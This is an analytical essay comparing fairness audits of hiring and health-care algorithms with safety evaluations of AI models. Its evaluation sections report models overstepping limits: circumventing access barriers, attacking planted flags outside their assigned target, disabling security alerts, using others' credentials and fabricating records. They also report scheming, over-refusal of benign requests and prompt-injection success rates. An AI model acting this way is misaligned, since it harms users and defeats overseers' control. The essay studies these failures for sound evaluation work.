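# What the Blind Spots of Disparity Audits Imply for Behavioral Safety Evaluation of AI

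## How disparity audits and AI safety evaluations work

A disparity audit tests whether an automated decision system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The system might rank job applicants or decide which patients get extra care. In a behavioral safety evaluation, a tester gives an AI model prompts or tasks and scores what it says or does for harm. Developers run these evaluations before releasing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Government institutes and outside firms run them too.

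Disparity audits grew out of employment law, and AI companies and research groups developed safety evaluations several decades later, but the two follow much the same procedure. An evaluator chooses what to measure, collects a limited set of cases, scores the system's behavior on them, and uses the result as evidence about untested cases. Disparity audits have a longer record, which includes some well-studied failures. For example, a health-care algorithm looked fair when researchers measured patients' costs but unfair when they measured patients' health. Whether safety evaluations can fail in the same ways depends on how each kind of test works.

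### A disparity audit in five steps

Take an invented employer who runs every job application through a scoring program and interviews the people with high scores.

The auditor begins by choosing a population. For hiring tools, *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York distinguishes historical data, which an employer collected while using the tool on real candidates, from test data, which is any other data. The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare and how finely to divide them. For example, an audit could compare women with men, or Hispanic women with white men.

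Next, the auditor needs an outcome that the employer records. Here it is an invitation to interview. For tools that produce a score but no decision, the New York rules use a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Neither outcome measures whether an applicant gets the job or does well in it.

The third choice is a measure. Suppose 200 men apply and 60 get interviews, while 150 women apply and 36 do. The selection rates are 60/200 = 30% and 36/150 = 24%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

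impact ratio = 24% / 30% = 0.8

An impact ratio only counts who gets through. Another measure, calibration, sets the score against what happened afterwards. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. With R for the score, Y for the later outcome and G for the group, calibration between groups a and b means that

E[Y | R = r, G = a] = E[Y | R = r, G = b] for every score r

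where E stands for the average. Say the program marks each applicant "high" or "low". Of the applicants marked "high", 80% would do the job well, among men and women alike; of those marked "low", 40% would, again in both groups. The program is calibrated. If 30% of men and 24% of women get a "high", and the employer interviews exactly those people, the impact ratio is 0.8. Now let only 15% of women get a "high". The ratio drops to 0.5 and the program is still calibrated, because a "high" means the same thing for a woman as for a man. An auditor who reports one of these measures has therefore said very little about the other. Calibration also takes more data, since somebody has to wait and record how people turned out.

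Auditors need a threshold to decide whether a result passes. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, gives a rule of thumb in its guidelines on selection procedures. Federal enforcement agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally won't if it is above. The invented employer's ratio is exactly four-fifths. If it had interviewed one fewer woman (35 of 150, or 23.3%), the ratio would be 0.78.

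The line is not absolute under the guidelines. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, selection rates of 30% and 24% give an impact ratio of 0.8 whatever the sample size. But the gap between them is about one standard error with 100 applicants in each group, which chance easily produces, and nearly ten standard errors with 10,000 in each group.

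This threshold may not last. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent a rule for White House review in October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, which likely include the guidance on adverse impact. The agency projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027. Employers would still face claims under the Civil Rights Act, so the ratio would still have some use without an official threshold.

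The last step is to publish a finding, usually a dated table of rates and ratios. Sometimes the law requires this. In New York City, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if information about a recent bias audit is public, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's notice of the rules (DCWP, 2023).

### From a prompt to a system card

Safety evaluations follow similar steps, and a single test can illustrate all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model, with a system card, which is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a model at release. One test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is called Respecting Warnings.

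The evaluators built simulated workplaces and gave the model jobs to do in them. Each run starts just after the model has hit a barrier, such as an error message denying it access. The model can stop there or look for another way to finish the job. A grader then labels the run. OpenAI wants the model to respect the barrier, so any attempt to get around it counts as a failure. At the highest reasoning setting, the failure rate was 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% for Astra.

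Evaluators first choose the inputs. They can write prompts, take them from real conversations, or have another AI model generate attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that small changes in wording can produce large changes in scores, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task. It also recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate attack, since either alone misses risks. OpenAI's main set of chat tests uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real traffic. Its staff built the set around cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI states that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

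The grader may be a person, a rule or another AI model. A rule is enough when success can be checked mechanically, such as whether a program obtained a particular file. The grader needs a written policy when the question requires judgment, such as whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

Even the rate can be defined in more than one way. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with twenty messages from the model, one of them harmful, scores 95% on that measure but would fail if the unit were the whole conversation. Tests against persistent attackers often use the stricter count, in which the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in fifteen attempts. When the security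 company Gray Swan allowed fifteen attempts per scenario to plant malicious instructions in material the model reads, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

After the evaluation, the developer must decide whether to release the model. A disparity audit can use a conventional threshold such as four-fifths, but no comparable number exists for general misbehavior, and OpenAI mostly compares Astra's rates with those of its predecessor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use, and another when it moves from internal use to outside customers. Reviewers consider the model together with its safeguards, including monitoring and the sandboxes that restrict what it can reach. The review can end in a refusal, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's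 safety standards.

### Capability and propensity

The Astra tests above mostly measure propensity, or what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Other tests measure capability, or what a model can do when it tries, and require nearly opposite conditions.

Evaluators running a capability test want the model's best effort, so they give it tools, time and repeated attempts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several such tests for a later pair of models. One measures whether the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy. Another has it diagnose failed research experiments from their code and logs. A high score isn't misbehavior; it counts toward a capability level, which determines the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement and that the smaller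 GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

A propensity test must give a model an opportunity to misbehave without instructing it to do so. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the solver must capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the test infrastructure, outside the assigned target. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the locations of the planted flags in 55.4% of runs. Astra made no such attacks and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

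A model could also score zero because it was too weak to attack the planted flag. That is unlikely for Astra, which OpenAI rates at "Critical", its top level of cyber capability. The capability result therefore helps to interpret the propensity result. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and provides little evidence about other tasks.

One successful run shows that a model has a capability, but repeated failures do not show that it lacks the capability, since it might have succeeded with a better prompt or if it were more inclined to attempt the task. For propensity, one bad run shows that the behavior can occur, but its frequency is undefined until someone specifies the circumstances.

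### OpenAI's three kinds of evidence

In December 2026 OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, a general account of its methods in which "alignment" means how far a model behaves as its developers intend. Its premise is that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so all measurements are proxies from narrower settings. The article describes three sources of evidence.

Fixed tests, which OpenAI calls static evals, are sets of tasks with defined grading criteria. Staff often write them after finding a failure, then run them on each new model to see whether the failure has returned. Because the tasks stay the same, results can be compared across models. But the tests cover only failures that somebody has thought to write down, and a model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently. OpenAI compared one such test with real use and found that models with better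 test scores also tended to do better in production. That supports using the test to rank models, though its failure rate may not match the one in production.

Observing models during training and real use shows how they handle work that no evaluator designed. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehavior while it trains a model and monitors the tasks its own employees give to AI agents. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An evaluator probably wouldn't have thought to test for that. But observers see only the work that happens to come in and the failures their monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and it is hard to compare two models when their users and tasks differ. OpenAI partly addresses this by having different models continue the same past conversations,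 a method known as deployment simulation.

For adversarial audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehavior. An auditor agent alters a task or its surroundings, watches the model's response, and adapts the next attempt. Such audits have found models that used other people's credentials and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes three auditing agents that researchers built, tested on models with planted faults, and used in audits of Anthropic's Claude models.

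An adversarial audit can show that a failure is possible and under what conditions, but not how common it is, because the auditor went looking for it. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), RBC-Ukraine's news report on the article, makes this point and adds that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit may find nothing only because its budget was too small. When an audit does find something, OpenAI's staff check it and turn it into a fixed test.

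### What a test estimates, and what people claim from it

One formula covers both kinds of test. The test estimates the average of a measured score over test inputs for the version tested. The claim that people want to make concerns average harm over real inputs for the version in use. Write M for the version that the tester examined, x for an input (a prompt, a task, a job application), s for the score and h for the harm itself. Then:

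test: S = average of s(M, x) over test inputs

claim: H = average of h(M′, x) over real inputs

M′ is the version in use, together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. S and H differ in several respects, so it helps to change one at a time. The percentages below are invented and describe a chatbot whose answers a grader marks as harmful or not.

| Average | What it counts | Inputs | System | Value |
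|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | grader's score | test inputs | version tested | 2.0% |
| A | actual harm | test inputs | version tested | 3.0% |
| B | actual harm | real inputs at the time of the test | version tested | 0.5% |
| C | actual harm | real inputs later, leaving out the system's own influence on them | version and setting in use | 0.8% |
| H | actual harm | real inputs later, with that influence | version and setting in use | 1.2% |

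The whole difference is then a sum of four gaps:

H − S = (A − S) + (B − A) + (C − B) + (H − C)

−0.8 = 1.0 − 2.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 (in percentage points)

This is true by arithmetic, whatever the numbers are. Each gap can be positive, negative, or zero, and two gaps can cancel out. In the invented example, the test overstates the harm, mainly because its prompts were harder than real ones.

A − S is the gap that comes from measuring a different outcome from the one of interest. For example, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) is about scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. Nobody can count scheming directly, so OpenAI and its partner, Apollo Research, counted "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. Similarly, the hiring audit uses the interview as a stand-in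 for a fair chance at the job.

The difference B − A comes from using different inputs. For example, a safety evaluation may use deliberately difficult prompts, and an audit of a hiring tool may use test data rather than data from the people who actually apply.

C − B comes from a difference in time or setting. The model may be updated after the test, or the same version may run under different instructions. In one set of simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 18.8% of cases without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 8.0% with one. The setting is harder to specify for a general-purpose model than for a hiring tool. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that fairness depends on context and that general-purpose models are used in many contexts, including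 some that nobody foresaw during development. They therefore decline to prescribe an outcome such as selection rates within 80% of each other.

H − C arises when the system changes its own inputs. If an employer's hiring tool keeps rejecting members of one group, fewer of them may apply. A chatbot's reply shapes the user's next message, and users who find a phrasing that works will use it again.

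The estimate has ordinary sampling error in addition to these four gaps. If the 2.0% came from 1,000 prompts, its standard error would be about 0.44 percentage points, and with 100,000 prompts it would be about 0.04. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not the four gaps.

The formula applies directly to propensity tests. A capability test measures success at a task, so a claim about harm requires a further assumption about who will use the capability and for what. Disparity audits also need an extra step, in which the auditor compares the groups' average results. This comparison offers some protection, because an error that changes both rates by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. If the tested groups have selection rates of 30% and 24% but real applicants have rates of 15% and 12%, the impact ratio is still 0.8. Comparing two models on one fixed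 test has the same advantage, provided that the test distorts both models' rates by the same factor. An estimate of how much harm one model will do has no second rate to divide by, so each gap between the test and real use affects it in full.

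## The outcome that the tester chooses to measure

Testers can rarely observe the harm that worries them, so they record a proxy outcome that is easier to measure. Comparing two groups cancels the resulting error, the gap A − S, only if the proxy is off by the same factor for both. In a well-known case from American health care, the factor differed between the groups.

### An algorithm that was fair on cost

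Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms, which produces a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, without using race.

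Outside researchers usually see only part of such a system. This team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and could link them to what later happened to the same patients. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program, and sent the cases of those above the 55th to their own doctors to consider.

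Obermeyer and colleagues checked the algorithm's score against two outcomes. The score was roughly calibrated by race for cost, so an auditor who checked only cost would have passed the algorithm. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 in the year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The algorithm would have failed a test that measured health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

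Both results are possible because the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict medical spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but transport, work and child care can still keep poorer patients away from the doctor, and distrust or a doctor's prejudice can reduce the care they get when they go. Sick patients who received little care had low costs, so the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were.

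Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that treating one chronic condition costs 1,000 a year in group A and 800 in group B, and that an algorithm predicts cost perfectly. Take the patients whose predicted cost is 4,000:

group A: 4,000 / 1,000 = 4 conditions

group B: 4,000 / 800 = 5 conditions

Among patients with a predicted cost of 4,000, the actual cost is also 4,000 in both groups, so the algorithm passes an audit on cost. It fails an audit on need, because those patients have four conditions in group A and five in group B. If the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least 4,000, it admits a group A patient with four conditions but not a group B patient with four, whose predicted cost is 3,200. Predicting cost better can't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

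To estimate how much the real gap mattered, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They repeatedly swapped White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is more an upper benchmark than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working algorithm has to predict.

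Another experiment is closer to what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
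| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels would be easy to justify. The patients selected by each label have fairly similar total costs, but the share who are Black nearly doubles from the first label to the last.

Doctors' judgment corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made the Black share 26.9%.

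The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, and kept the rest of the algorithm the same, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The Society of Actuaries had already assessed this algorithm and nine other widely used ones by how well they predicted cost. That is a reasonable way to check whether an algorithm does what its makers intended, but it can't show that they chose the wrong thing to predict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that a calibrated algorithm can still preserve a bias in the recorded outcome. If police are quicker to accuse minorities of breaking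 parole, for example, a score can be calibrated on those accusations and still be unfair.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for how much the program would help a patient. Someone with five well-managed conditions may gain less from it than someone with two neglected ones. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the study makes the same assumption. It shows that illness is a better label than cost for this purpose, but not that it is the best one.

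### Refusals as a measure of harm prevented

For chatbots, a common proxy is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Testers can count refusals quickly, but they don't see any actual harm, which would come later, when somebody acted on an answer.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, based on whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. A refusal rate measures neither likelihood nor severity. The definition also covers innocent but high-risk requests, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A model that refuses to answer gives no dangerous information, but the user may guess the dose and take the drug anyway.

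The problem is clearest with suicide and self-harm. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic points out that a model could score well by refusing every question on the subject, even though it offered no support and directed nobody to human help. Anthropic counts that as a failure. The health-care algorithm had a very similar flaw, because low spending on a sick patient was treated as a sign of health, just as refusing to talk to someone in crisis can be treated as a sign of safety. In both cases, the measure counts the absence of a service as a good result.

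In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and hold back the operational details that would enable an attack. A test with two labels, "refused" and "complied", has no good place for an answer like that. The grader can add its own error: according to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI grader may mark a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though the harmful information is there as well. (Single questions also miss users who work up to a harmful request over a long conversation.)

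One partial repair is to test harmless requests too. *RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle questions about biological research, includes nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. On refusals alone they look much the same. On benign prompts, their refusal rates run from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The test's headline measure subtracts one rate from the other:

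J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything gets 100% − 100% = 0. Kimi can get at most 9 points, and Grok gets at least 92.

This formula weights the two rates equally, for no obvious reason. Blocking a biologist wastes an afternoon, while helping the wrong person could be far worse. On the other hand, benign requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that also combines the two rates but gives refusals more weight. The company justifies this weighting on the grounds that the index covers harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index leaves out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These limits are sensible because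 refusal is a much better proxy when nobody has a good reason to ask, but they also mean that a high score covers less than the name "Safety Index" suggests.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Gelling and colleagues asked several models to recommend jobs for people with varied profiles. Gemini declined to recommend any job to a person with a female name. A count of refusals might record this as caution, but a disparity auditor could recognize it as unequal treatment.

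Other evaluators have moved from counting refusals to describing what a good response contains. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers who study users' wellbeing to state exactly what counts as a pass, and to treat both harm and excessive refusal as failures. The Collective Intelligence Project's post *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* goes further and proposes "green lines", tests of whether a model moved a conversation toward a good outcome. People disagree more about good outcomes than about terrible ones, so these tests depend heavily on who writes the standard.

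Transluce, an independent research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental-health crisis and 77 variants of AI models, and examined 14 kinds of behavior. Newer models were much better at responding to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A single refusal rate would have hidden that difference. Because the users were simulated, the study could measure only the quality of the responses, not whether they left anyone better off.

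### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many evaluation suites as limited indicators of capability or safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that models with higher scores on general tests of ability also tended to score higher on many safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in general and report its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress in safety.

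The UK AI Security Institute has since published a larger statistical analysis. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, took the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it is used to separate the ability of the student from the difficulty of the question. In a common form of the model, the chance of passing a question is

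P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the level of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a = 1, a model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time, and a model two units above it passes about 88% of the time. Researchers estimate all of these numbers together from the table of passes and failures.

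Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explain most of the variation between models on the eight benchmarks: refusal strictness (how readily a model refuses), truthfulness and contextual harm. A model that does well on all eight has therefore done well on about three things rather than eight independent ones.

The benchmarks are also much longer than they need to be. For several of them, about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, were enough to recover the full score. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. That is useful if the full score is worth having, but the short test has any flaws of the long one, just as an accurate predictor of medical costs has any flaws that come from using costs as the measure.

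Although statistics of this kind can reveal what a group of benchmarks has in common, they can't recover what the designers never recorded. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines these omissions by reviewing how researchers built 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a standard list of attacks. Another 33 search for new versions of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for behavior that nobody had anticipated.

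Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and just 14 of those include a principled reason for their severity levels.

A refusal rate that ignores severity can rank models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, 95 ask for things that any search engine would supply and 5 ask for something that would really help an attacker. Model P refuses the 95 and answers the 5, while Model Q refuses the 5 and 80 of the others. P's refusal rate is 95% and Q's is 85%, even though P answered every request that would really help an attacker and Q answered none of them.

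Yu and colleagues suggest estimating harm by combining the failure rate with how common the request is in real use and how bad the result would be. In their example, they express harm in money and estimate a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform under typical assumptions. This calculation is more informative than a pass rate because its assumptions are stated. But liability is another cost used as a proxy for harm. If some people who are harmed never complain or sue, an estimate in money would miss them, much as the health-care algorithm missed patients who seldom saw a doctor.

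### A biology quiz and a laboratory

For dangerous capabilities, the proxy is even further from the harm. Developers want to know whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but they can't test that directly. The simplest substitute is a set of questions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes two that developers have used: GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills in biological research. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

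Scores like these show that a model has a lot of the relevant knowledge. To get a dangerous result from that knowledge, a beginner still has to ask the right question, recognize a good answer, and carry it out by hand with real materials.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested those later steps in a randomized laboratory trial. They assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks that together represented a procedure used to produce viruses. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all the tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

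The trial was too small to show that the models gave no help. About four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the tasks, compared with about five of the 76 in the internet group. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6 points in favor of AI. At the end of that range most favorable to AI, it would have nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

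The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as a third of novices succeeding with AI help, but weak evidence about a modest one, which could still matter when the harm is catastrophic. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, which hints at a modest effect, although the differences were not statistically significant. The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so it is little evidence about trained biologists or later models.

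Anthropic has used an intermediate kind of test, in which people work with a model on a realistic problem and experts grade the plan they produce. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

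These measures are closer to the harm than a quiz is, and a developer can collect them while a model is still new. But they rely on people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, whereas researchers running a randomized trial observe people who don't have it. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model didn't reach the company's next biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have reached it. Unless outsiders know that number, a better measurement does little to help them judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

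### Passing because the system is bad at the task

A hiring program that scored applicants by tossing a coin would do very well in a disparity audit, even though its scores would not help the employer choose better workers. About half of each group would get a "high", so the impact ratio would be close to 1.0. If men and women would do the job equally well on average, the program would also be calibrated, because the scores would be unrelated to job performance in both groups.

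Webster found something like this when testing eight AI platforms that people use to screen résumés. One experiment used matched, fictitious résumés that differed in signals of race and gender. In another, some résumés described experience that did not fit the job, or contained manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased in the first experiment failed to tell relevant experience from irrelevant in the second. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends that auditors always test competence along with bias. Other models did show bias, which varied with the job and the combination of race and gender, so incompetence doesn't explain every result.

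AI developers have relied on the argument that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. The publication Transformer calls this "safety-through-incompetence". Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that companies implicitly used low benchmark scores to make this argument.

The comparison with hiring is limited here. An incompetent résumé screener does harm because it turns away good applicants for no reason, but a model that can't help with a biological weapon is safe in that respect, whatever its inclinations. For misuse of that kind, testers can infer safety from weakness, provided that they tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance.

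It is much less sound for propensity. As with Astra and the planted flags, a clean record is weak evidence unless the model was capable of misbehaving. A propensity test therefore also needs a capability check, just as Webster's mismatched résumés test whether a screener could have told candidates apart.

Safety that depends on incompetence also lasts only until models become capable enough to do harm. In the Transformer article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable would fail within about a year. Given Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI can't make that argument about the model's risk of enabling cyberattacks, so it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

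Shlegeris's organization works on one way to test this, called a control evaluation. The evaluators assume that a model is trying to defeat the safeguards, have people devise strategies for it, and see whether it succeeds. A pass again depends on the model's inability to do harm, but now with monitors and other restrictions in place. That argument can last longer because developers can strengthen the safeguards as models improve. It too fails if the evaluators' strategies are weaker than the ones a model would devise.

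### When a proxy is good enough

Testers can still reasonably use proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the choice to predict cost as reasonable because insurers record costs carefully, sicker patients tend to cost more, and the care programs exist partly to save money. Safety evaluators have an even stronger reason to use proxies, because measuring the real outcome would require waiting until people get hurt.

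Speed matters a lot when a developer releases several models a year. Hong and colleagues published their trial of mid-2025 models in February 2026, whereas a model can answer a set of biology questions in an afternoon. A quick test can also give early warning. If a model does badly despite a serious effort to get its best performance, it probably can't teach the subject to a novice. If it does well, the developer knows that a slower, more realistic test is worth paying for. Doctors use cheap screening tests in much the same way and don't treat a positive result as a diagnosis.

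The case for using a proxy to compare groups or models is weaker, because the proxy's relation to the harm can differ between them. Cost failed because Black patients were sicker than White patients at the same level of spending. Refusal rates fail as a comparison when models refuse different things, as P and Q did. The relation can also change when developers start to train on the proxy, which is one reason user approval was a poor guide to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

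The health-care study's procedure is the most useful part for safety evaluators to copy. The researchers kept the scores, replaced the outcome, and checked whether the verdict changed. An evaluator can do the same with saved conversations, grading them separately for refusal, for whether they contain information somebody could misuse, and for whether a person in trouble got useful help. If the ranking of the models stays the same, the choice of measure matters less than critics fear. If it changes, the evaluator has to decide which outcome the safety claim is about.

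Evaluators can't get data like the hospital's, which let the researchers look up how ill each patient turned out to be. A developer usually doesn't know what a user did after closing the chat, and for the worst harms, such as a biological attack, there are hardly any past cases to learn from. Regrading conversations can therefore show that proxies disagree, but not which of them is closest to the harm. To find that out, evaluators need experiments like the laboratory trial, with enough participants to detect an effect large enough to matter.

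## Rare groups of people and rare inputs

A test that measures the right outcome can still miss serious harm if it reports only an average. A system may treat most people well and a few very badly, or behave well on nearly every prompt and dangerously on one in a million. A disparity audit can miss harm to a subgroup of people who share several attributes, such as older women of one ethnicity, and a safety evaluation can miss failures that occur only on unusual prompts or in unusual circumstances. Sampling error seemed harmless for a chatbot that failed on 2% of prompts, but it becomes the main difficulty when failures are this rare.

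### A rule that looks fair by sex and by race

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a small example of the problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, adapted here to the hiring audit. An employer has 400 applicants, split equally between men and women and between two racial groups, A and B. The program selects every man in group A, every woman in group B, and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B | Selection rate |
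|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, or one racial group with the other, finds an impact ratio of 1.0, but a woman in group A has no chance of being selected. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. It can arise unintentionally, and in their experiments, standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

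They propose a stricter standard, which applies to subgroups as well as to whole groups:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the largest violation that the auditor will tolerate. For all men, the result is 0.5 × 0 = 0. For men in group A, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the program fails if γ is 0.05.

Multiplying each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population makes the standard lenient about disparities in small subgroups. Suppose a program selects half of applicants overall but rejects everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants. The violation is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which passes easily. Kearns and colleagues accept this because a sample contains too few members of a tiny subgroup to measure its rate well. As a result, the improved standard gives the least protection to the people an audit is most likely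 to overlook.

An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people. Any imperfect program is unfair to the set of people it misjudges, and the auditor can always define that set afterwards. So the auditor has to choose a class of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of the protected attributes (race, sex, religion and so on).

### Why checking every subgroup is hard

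With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. The main obstacle is computation rather than data collection, because the size-weighted standard needs a sample that grows only in proportion to d. The auditor has to find the worst-treated subgroup without checking every one, and Kearns and colleagues prove that this is as hard as a known problem in machine learning.

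Trying to guess the program's decisions from protected attributes alone shows the connection. In the example above, someone who knows only an applicant's sex will be right half the time. Someone who guesses "selected" for men in group A and "rejected" for everybody else will be right 75% of the time. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for programs that select half of applicants, a subgroup helps with guessing if and only if it gets different treatment from other applicants, with some loss in the size of the gap.

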